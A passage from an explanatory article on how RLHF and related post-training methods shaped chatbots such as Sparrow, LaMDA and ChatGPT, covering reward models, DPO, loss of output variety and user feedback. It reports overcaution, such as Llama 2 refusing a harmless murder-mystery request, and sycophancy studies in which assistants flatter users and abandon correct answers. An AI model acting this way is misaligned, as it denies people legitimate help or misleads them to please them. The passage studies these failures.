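The data from each job trained a separate reward model. The preference model learned to predict which reply raters would choose. The rule model took a conversation and a rule as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was the sum of its preference score and its average score across the rules, with small adjustments for length and format.

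Raters judged conversations more consistently against specific rules than against a general ban on harm. Agreement between two raters of the same conversation was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for harm in general, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who tried to make the assistant break one specific rule also found failures that others rarely thought to look for, such as giving financial advice.

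Glaese and colleagues also went further than Anthropic towards training on conversations. They had Sparrow generate both the user's and the assistant's messages, and added acceptable ones to the conversation history used in later training, up to a limit of 12 messages. But they still rewarded each message separately, without counting its effect on later messages.

To answer a user, the full system writes four replies without searching. It also writes two search queries, takes two results for each, and writes one reply based on each result. It then picks the best of the eight replies by this score:

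score = σ(P − P_avg) × (R_1 × R_2 × … × R_n)^(1/n)

P is the preference model's score for the reply, and P_avg is its average score on a set of test replies. σ is the logistic function used in InstructGPT's reward model. R_1 to R_n are the estimated probabilities that the reply follows each of the n rules, and the second factor is their geometric mean.

Suppose one reply scores 2 points above the average preference score but has a mean of 0.6 on the rules. Its total is 0.88 × 0.6, or 0.53. A second reply scores 1 point above average but has a mean of 0.9 on the rules. Its total is 0.73 × 0.9, or 0.66, so Sparrow sends the second reply.

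If the chosen reply used a search result, the user sees that passage too. Raters judged whether such answers were plausible and whether the passage supported them. The table gives the share that passed both tests:

| Model | One reply | Best of eight replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a prompt | 70% | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

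The 78% in the last row is the figure usually given for Sparrow, but reinforcement learning accounts for little of it. The fine-tuned model, trained to imitate replies that raters preferred, reached 76% when it could also choose from eight replies. The two-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. Choosing among replies made a much larger difference, at least for the fine-tuned model.

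A supported answer can still be false if the web page is wrong. In a smaller check of 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow, the researchers rated about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. They rated 63% fully true, compared with 44% for prompted Chinchilla without search. Since the two systems differed in both search and training, the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF either.

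Reinforcement learning made raters prefer Sparrow's replies more often and helped it follow its rules. When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, about a third of the rate for prompted Chinchilla. The version that combined reinforcement learning with choosing from eight replies did best on both preference and rule-following. When Glaese and colleagues rewarded only raters' preferences, the replies became more popular but broke more rules, much like those of Anthropic's helpful-only policies. Adding the rule model and hostile conversations to the training reduced the rate of rule-breaking.

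The 8% is an average, and Sparrow did no better than the baselines on several rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the raters from upsetting material. Search could also make these failures worse by finding a convincing page to support medical advice or a stereotype.

Training also increased some biases that are visible only across many replies. On ambiguous questions about people from different groups, where the right answer is that one cannot tell, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. A score of 0 means no tendency either way, and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. The score seems to have risen mainly because Sparrow had become less likely to say it did not know.

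### LaMDA's filters and rankings

Google's LaMDA, which had 137 billion parameters, learned from human labels on single replies instead of comparisons between replies. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) had five crowdworkers mark whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting. Other workers checked a separate set of replies against a list of safety objectives.

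The researchers then fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these labels, so that one model could both write replies and judge them. For each message, it writes several candidates and discards any whose predicted safety is too low. It ranks the rest by this sum:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

For example, a reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 3.4. A reply with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 ranks higher, with 3.5, although it is slightly less likely to make sense.

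Sparrow chooses among its candidates in much the same way, but DeepMind also used its reward models to train the policy, which makes good candidates more likely. Choosing among candidates requires no reinforcement learning, but the chatbot has to generate several replies for every one it sends. Reinforcement learning requires extra computation during training but adds none when the chatbot replies.

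LaMDA's labels influenced its writing through imitation. Thoppilan and colleagues ran the same classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the best 800,000 and fine-tuned LaMDA on them. They also trained it to check its drafts with a search system, using examples in which workers had looked up the facts and rewritten the reply. Like BlenderBot 3, it learned to search by copying people's corrections. Glaese and colleagues, who compared Sparrow with both chatbots, state that neither used reinforcement learning.

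Human raters found 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible, and known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. Before fine-tuning, larger models were barely safer than small ones, so the human labels improved safety in a way that size alone did not. The 73.2% is not comparable with Sparrow's 78%, which covers only answers that came with a search result. Nobody tested LaMDA, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant on the same conversations, so their papers don't show which method worked best.

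### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) explained ChatGPT's training in three short paragraphs of its launch announcement. It named RLHF as the method and wrote that it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT, but with slight differences in the data collection setup". The description matches the narrow sense of RLHF at each stage:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Labellers, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could draw on replies suggested by a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had recast as dialogue.
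2. **Reward model.** Trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** OpenAI trained the policy against the reward model with PPO, and went through the process several times.

Ranking alternative replies in the middle of a conversation trained ChatGPT's reward model to judge a reply in context, as Anthropic's comparisons did. OpenAI also repeated the process, much as Anthropic did in its weekly rounds. This repetition was a larger change from InstructGPT than OpenAI's "slight differences" suggests, because InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from models that had not been trained with PPO.

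OpenAI said it fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. That description fits both code-davinci-002, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which had already been trained with FeedME. ChatGPT may therefore have started from a model that already followed instructions.

The announcement leaves out much of what OpenAI had published about InstructGPT:

- the size of the model, and which GPT-3.5 model it started from
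- the number of conversations, rankings and rounds of training
- who the trainers were and what instructions they followed
- the size of the reward model and the strength of the KL penalty
- whether OpenAI mixed in pretraining text to protect other abilities
- any test results, for the finished model or for the version before PPO

It also does not separate the effect of training from that of the Moderation API, a filter that OpenAI used to warn about or block some unsafe content. A user whose request failed could not always tell which was responsible.

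OpenAI gave examples instead of measurements. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him if he had come. InstructGPT's developers had expected better-chosen training prompts to make it less likely to accept false premises. ChatGPT's reply fits that expectation, but a single example picked by the company is weak evidence. It also cannot show whether the written conversations or the reinforcement learning caused the difference.

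In announcing ChatGPT, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" and described this as a lesson from earlier models. InstructGPT's results only partly support the claim, since its rate of invented facts rose again after PPO.

OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's long-winded replies to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to excessive optimization against the reward model. It also explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to correct false answers, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Training the model to imitate trainers' answers was also a problem, because the right reply depends on what the model knows, while a trainer's answer reflects what the trainer knows. A model that copies a confident answer may learn to sound confident about things it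 doesn't know.

ChatGPT also usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. OpenAI did not explain why, but one would expect this if training rewarded each reply before the user could respond, as it did with InstructGPT.

### Reasons for ChatGPT's success

*ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (Heaven, 2023) reported estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its release. OpenAI staff had not expected this, and told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that they had regarded it as a research preview. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, said the company had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

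Fedus recalled to The Verge (2024) that about 10% of an early test group used the chatbot every day, and that two of the testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. These are memories of a small, invited group, but they suggest that the chatbot strongly attracted some people before it was famous.

The base model alone cannot explain ChatGPT's success, since customers had been using GPT-3.5 models through OpenAI's API for months. On OpenAI's podcast in 2025, a speaker who had attended meetings about the launch recalled that the evaluation scores looked like "the same thing". In this account, the interface had changed, so people did not have to prompt as much. But some of the credit belongs to post-training, because a base model behind a chat window would still have continued a question with more questions.

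Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that usability mattered, "both the RLHF and the interface to it", rather than the underlying model. He may have used "RLHF" loosely to mean everything OpenAI did after base training, which would include the conversations written by trainers as well as the reinforcement learning.

RLHF alone was not enough to bring a model into mass use. Two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another model trained with PPO, but it did not become widely known. It was available through an API and a page for developers, while ChatGPT was free to anyone with an account. Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow had both RLHF and dialogue training, but the public could not try them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind had decided against releasing Sparrow for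 safety reasons, and LaMDA was available only in a test environment.

BlenderBot 3 had a free chat page in August 2022 but never attracted an audience like ChatGPT's, so free access alone does not explain ChatGPT's popularity. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the difference, because BlenderBot 3 also had a different base model, was open only to adults in the United States, and often changed the subject when it detected a risk.

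ChatGPT's popularity probably came from a combination of a capable base model, post-training that let people use it without special prompts, and free access through a familiar chat page. How much reinforcement learning contributed is unknown. The supervised stage alone would have taught the model to hold a conversation, and OpenAI published no comparison between that version and the one it released. InstructGPT's results make it likely that people would have preferred the version trained with PPO, but they don't make it likely that people would have ignored the supervised version.

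## What reinforcement learning adds beyond fine-tuning on examples

ChatGPT's release did not show whether a good assistant needs reinforcement learning. From 2023, researchers with open base models tried to make assistants more cheaply by fine-tuning on a small set of excellent examples, writing a careful prompt, or training directly on comparisons between responses. In short exchanges, the results often came close to those of RLHF models, but prompting did much worse after the first reply.

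### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that elaborate post-training is mostly unnecessary. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. This idea was already popular, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as widely recognized that SFT mainly unlocks abilities and does not add new ones.

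If the hypothesis is right, a few good examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from Reddit. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the replies kept to the style of a helpful assistant. Thirteen examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request.

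Crowdworkers then compared the result, LIMA, with other chat models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, Google's Bard's 58%, Anthropic's Claude's 46% and GPT-4's 43%. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's larger, less selective set of 52,000 examples.

These percentages include ties, so people preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. People most often cite the result against text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, as evidence against RLHF, but the two models came from different companies and had different base models. The people who wrote the test prompts had also been in close contact with those who wrote the training prompts, and Zhou and colleagues admit that this led to some shared assumptions. A fairer test would have also trained LIMA's own base model with RLHF.

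In smaller experiments, the quality and variety of examples mattered more than their number. ChatGPT graded the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model on a six-point scale. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not improve the model's score, but filtering the answers for quality and style raised it by half a point.

LIMA was weaker in conversation, since none of its 1,000 training examples had more than one turn. It failed on 15 of 42 replies in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. They took this as a sign that the base model already had the ability to converse, though ten conversations is a small test.

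LIMA also answered only 6 of 10 malicious requests safely. When a user planned to slip something into a barking dog's food, it suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues warn that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can easily produce a weak reply. Reinforcement learning might well help here, because it scores many of the model's own replies, including the unlucky ones. The crowdworkers saw only a single reply per prompt, so their ratings are a poor test of whether it does.

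### URIAL: a prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, removed the training altogether. They first measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama 2 Chat, an RLHF model from Meta, write replies to 1,000 prompts. For each token in a reply, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Two models trained only with SFT gave similar results.

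This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. In a reply of 200 tokens, the remaining 8% is 16 tokens, and a single one can determine the course of the reply. Once a reply begins "I cannot", a base model will readily continue the refusal, so the method counts nearly all of the refusal as unchanged, even though the base model might have answered the question on its own.

Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a prompt for base models. It contains general instructions and three questions with example answers. At 1,011 tokens, it is much shorter than Anthropic's 4,600-word prompt of 2021. The answers open with a greeting, list their points and end with a friendly summary. In one, the assistant declines to help the user torture a friend who stole money and suggests going to the police.

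GPT-4 marked replies to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT marked safety on 200 hostile ones. These are the averages over all six:

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
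| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

When people compared the two 70-billion-parameter versions on a sample of 100 prompts, they preferred URIAL 16.5% of the time and the RLHF model 8.4%, and called the rest ties. The RLHF model lost some marks for being too cautious. When asked for a good twist for a murder mystery, it refused to promote "harmful or illegal activities" and proposed a scavenger hunt. Lin and colleagues named coding, mathematics and agents as areas where prompts probably could not replace training.

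### Retests of prompting

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, where every question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores the answers out of ten. They also had access to GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI has never released publicly.

| Model | URIAL, first reply | URIAL, follow-up | Post-trained, first reply | Post-trained, follow-up |
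|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral, 7 billion (v0.1) | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on first replies with Llama 2 70B and the older Mistral, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, but lost with the other base models. It lost on follow-ups with every model, partly because the prompt contained no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added some, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the 7.73 of Meta's post-trained version.

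Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues always chose the most likely token and penalized repetition. With those settings, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first replies without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse when the settings made the choice of tokens more random. The post-trained version did about equally well at every setting, so post-training had made its less likely replies good too.

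The post-trained models in this table went through different mixtures of SFT, preference training and RLHF, so their lead doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed. Zhao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving a model the same high-quality examples either in a prompt or as SFT data. The two methods produced almost equally good first replies, but SFT was clearly better on follow-ups, where the prompted model did worse than the base model without examples. Imitating examples through SFT therefore accounts for at least some of the post-trained models' advantage in conversation.

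### What "superficial" could mean

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's evidence came from chat, where style matters a lot. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's answers 0.24% of the time.

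A judge that so often prefers a well-written wrong answer can't establish that post-training teaches only style. The same doubt applies to evidence in favour of RLHF, much of which also consists of preferences. However, the judge did prefer the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%, on questions that required combining several facts.

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that about 100 examples were enough to remove most of the models' formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. They concluded that the hypothesis is an over-simplification at best.

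Part of this disagreement is about words, since "already has the ability" can mean several things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring how much information one has to add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is a task, δ is the target score and θ is the model. P is a program whose length is measured in bits, and P_θ is the same program with access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, so LIMA and URIAL are both attempts to find a short program. On this reading, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a base model is available.

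Some of the programs they found were tiny. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to solve 72.2% of GSM8K, while none of the base models they tested had solved more than 29.6% unaided. Getting the last few points took far more information, which fits what Raghavendra and colleagues had seen. After post-training, very little added information was needed for good performance. The base model of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little from anything beyond about 10,000 bits. However, its post-training data had included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain some of this difference.

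Their measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. A short set of changes may still take thousands of human judgements to discover, so RLHF could be "superficial" in this sense yet necessary in practice.

Lambert holds a similar view, which he calls the elicitation theory. In his account, the base model limits how well the final model can perform, and post-training brings it closer to that limit. His example is OLMoE, an open model whose average test score rose from 38.44 to 45.62 in four months when its developers changed only the post-training.

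Post-training barely changed GPT-4's exam scores but greatly improved its replies in conversation. OpenAI's technical report of March 2023 compared the base model and the finished model on multiple-choice questions from a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF 74.0%. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the finished model's follow-up replies scored 9.03 and the prompted base model's 5.04. "RLHF" in OpenAI's comparison covers everything done after base training, including SFT, so neither result isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

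### SFT and RLHF on unfamiliar inputs

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares SFT and RLHF versions of the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which LIMA did not do. For the first task, summarizing Reddit posts, the SFT data was about 120,000 posts with summaries, and the reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons. For the second, following instructions, the paper uses models that the AlpacaFarm team had already trained.

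Kirk and colleagues tested each model on inputs like its training data and on unfamiliar ones. For the summarization models, the unfamiliar inputs were news articles. For the instruction-following models, they were a broader set of requests, and then requests with several steps that built on one another. GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference answers. RLHF did better than SFT on familiar inputs, and its advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less like the training data.

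This is some of the clearest evidence that RLHF adds something to imitation. It has the same weakness as OpenAI's InstructGPT results, because the RLHF models benefited from human comparisons that the SFT models never saw. The instruction-following SFT model had also learned by copying text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. That may have made it better than an SFT model trained on ordinary examples, in which case the experiment understates how much RLHF adds.

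Later work casts doubt on the claim that SFT memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), much of the apparent memorization comes from training on a single fixed wording of the instructions. When the examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tests. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. In a simplified model of training, SFT handles new problems well as long as its examples give enough weight to every method those problems need. Reinforcement learning explores and ends up spreading probability more evenly over the methods that work.

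Neither of these studies is about chat, but they suggest that better examples might have closed part of the gap that Kirk and colleagues found.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning, starts from the same goal as RLHF: a high average reward r(x, y), minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Leaving out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in for InstructGPT, the policy that best meets this goal has an exact formula:

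π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the starting model's probability of writing reply y to prompt x, and π*(y | x) is the ideal policy's. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. If the starting model gives two replies probabilities of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0, the ideal policy gives them 0.73 and 0.27 when β is 1. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty and changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12.

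The formula is no use for writing replies, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. But it can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Only the difference between two replies' scores matters to a reward model's loss, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The policy's own log ratios can therefore stand in for the reward model's scores, which gives the loss for one comparison:

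L_DPO(θ) = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

π_θ is the policy in training, y_w is the reply that the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function from InstructGPT's reward model. At the start the policy equals π_ref, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log ratio of the preferred reply to 3 and lowers the other's to −2. With β at 0.1, the difference of 5 becomes 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47.

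DPO keeps RLHF's comparisons, its assumption about how scores determine choices, and its constraint that keeps the policy close to the starting model. It drops the separate reward model, the value function and, most importantly, the new replies that the policy generates during PPO. Developers can train on a fixed set of comparisons, in a process much like SFT.

DPO cannot correct a fault that appears only as the policy changes unless it trains on new replies from the changed policy. Its loss can also fall while the preferred and rejected replies both become less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls faster. The lost probability then moves to replies that nobody has judged, the same risk that led Meta's researchers to design the CRINGE loss.

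DPO has done better than PPO in some direct comparisons and worse in others. In the paper that introduced DPO, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. DPO was also slightly ahead in Meta's AlpacaFarm test. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found PPO better by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks, while better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Lambert, who used DPO to build several open models, estimates as a rule of thumb that it achieves about 80% or more of the final performance and is far simpler and cheaper to run. As the AlpacaFarm results suggested, the choice between PPO and DPO seems to matter less than having preference comparisons to train on at all.

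### Longer replies

If labellers tend to choose longer replies, as OpenAI said ChatGPT's trainers did, the policy can easily raise its score by writing more. The replies that Lin and colleagues collected are consistent with this. The RLHF version of Llama 2 7B averaged 247 words per reply, compared with 185 for Vicuna, an SFT model from the same base, and 200 for the base model with URIAL. At 70 billion parameters, the RLHF model averaged 258 words and the base model with URIAL averaged 171. GPT-4 still rated URIAL's replies slightly higher for depth, 4.30 against 4.28, so the extra words had not made the RLHF model's answers more thorough. The training data of these models differed in many ways, so preferences may not account for all of the difference in length.

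Another reason DPO can lengthen replies is that the log ratio of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so a long reply can produce a large difference through many tiny changes. One remedy, used in Tülu 3, is to divide each log ratio by the number of tokens in the reply.

The way developers measure progress can also encourage length. Lin and colleagues point out that leaderboards based on overall win rates tend to favour longer answers, so they had GPT-4 score each quality separately to see whether a longer reply is clearer or more accurate.

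### Less variety and too much certainty

RLHF can also turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer rhyming poems and 40% prefer unrhymed ones. To predict this split, a reward model must score rhyming poems about 0.41 higher. If the starting model writes each kind half the time, the formula for the ideal policy with β = 0.1 gives rhyming poems 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal policy but pushes the model in this direction. The example is invented, but *Generative AI mode collapse* lists models refusing to write unrhymed poems as one effect of such training.

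The same pressure may explain why RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. Base training rewards accurate probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the answer itself. On multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's technical report, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. These figures measure the model's internal probabilities, which users don't see, and are little guide to how confident GPT-4 sounded in words.

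Kirk and colleagues measured variety by generating 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. RLHF models gave substantially less varied replies to the same prompt than SFT models did. On some measures, their replies to different prompts were also more alike, suggesting that the models tended to write in one style regardless of the prompt.

*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, which mentions ChatGPT's apparent inability to tell more than a handful of jokes, finds that the effect of SFT and reward-based training on variety depends on whether one measures single tokens or whole replies. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that, in experiments on maths problems, SFT increased the number of plausible next tokens compared with the base model, while reinforcement learning restricted them. The reward in these experiments was based on correct answers,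 not human preferences.

The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks. The "Think" version reasons at length before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. A third group skipped the first two stages. The researchers generated 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a share of the base model's variety:

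| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7% | 93% |

SFT caused most of the loss of variety in both the Think and Instruct versions, which contradicts the common view that preference training is the main cause. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million replies written by only two other models, while the Instruct version's data came from a wider range of sources. The Instruct version started from the Think version after its SFT stage, and further SFT on the broader data restored some of the lost variety.

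The reinforcement learning here used no human preferences, so it is not RLHF. The closest stage to RLHF in this recipe is DPO, during which the Instruct version lost 23 points. These results are therefore compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, whose SFT models had not learned from such a narrow source. But they rule out a general rule that SFT preserves variety and preference training destroys it.

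Accuracy followed a different pattern from variety. The base model answered 56% of GSM8K problems correctly. The Think version reached 92% after SFT and 93% at the end, so the later stages added almost nothing on this test. Given 16 attempts at each problem, even the base model solved nearly all of them at least once. Post-training made it reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally, much as the elicitation theory predicts.

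Some loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers add variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct replies. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss came from correct replies becoming more alike. On a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes.

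The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in stories. The finished Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model, as judged by another language model, but their stories were much more alike in content. Their wording was more varied than the base model's, so counting different phrases would have missed this similarity. Models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all the base model's variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's.

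Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fix the loss of variety once a model is in use. When they stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, this restored almost none of the variety and made many answers worse. They also cite research in which raising the temperature failed to restore it. This is good evidence against two simple fixes, but it doesn't rule out more sophisticated ways of choosing tokens, one of which they list among the proposed remedies.

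Most of the other proposed remedies change the training. One reverses the KL penalty. The usual penalty is an average over the policy's own replies, so it only slightly penalizes the policy for abandoning a good reply that the starting model would sometimes have given. The reversed penalty averages over the starting model's replies, so it penalizes this heavily. Other proposals reward the policy for spreading probability across many replies, or change preference training to favour replies that are both good and unusual. In Olmo 3, a wider range of SFT data recovered a median of 40% of the variety that the Think version had lost at the same stage.

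## Users' own ratings as a training signal

Paid labellers made most of the judgements described so far. Users of a popular chatbot also judge its answers when they press a thumbs-up button, send a heart, complain or rephrase a request. BlenderBot 3 had rating buttons in 2022, and by 2025 both OpenAI and Meta had used such reactions as a reward in training. These reactions are cheap and come from people who wanted the answer, but they can also teach a chatbot to please its users even when that harms them.

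### What a reaction records

A user who presses thumbs-up has usually seen only one reply, which leaves no comparison to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much information this loses. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair at random, and trained a reward model to classify the remaining replies as preferred or rejected. This model predicted people's choices only about 3% less accurately than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

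A bigger problem is that users choose when to react. On Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, only about one message in a thousand gets a heart (a "love" reaction). *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes similar data from the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question that came before it. They also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the activity without judging the reply.

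Asking for ratings more often would give more data, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites evidence that frequent requests make users less satisfied. The paper studies mouse movements and eye tracking as substitutes for ratings. Some users also rate dishonestly, which is why Meta developed filters for BlenderBot 3's feedback.

### Sycophancy and what raters prefer

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* counts flattery as well as agreement as sycophancy. Sycophancy can arise from human feedback. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, a reward model will score agreement higher, and the policy will learn to agree.

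Assistants can also be sycophantic when the raters are not ordinary users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

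To see whether people favour this behaviour when comparing replies, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

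The reward model used for Claude 2 had a similar mixture of preferences. The researchers wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and the reward model scored a reply that agreed above a brief correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts with a related reward model, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

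As Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards what users liked, and it repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model only to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated fewer mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute to sycophancy.

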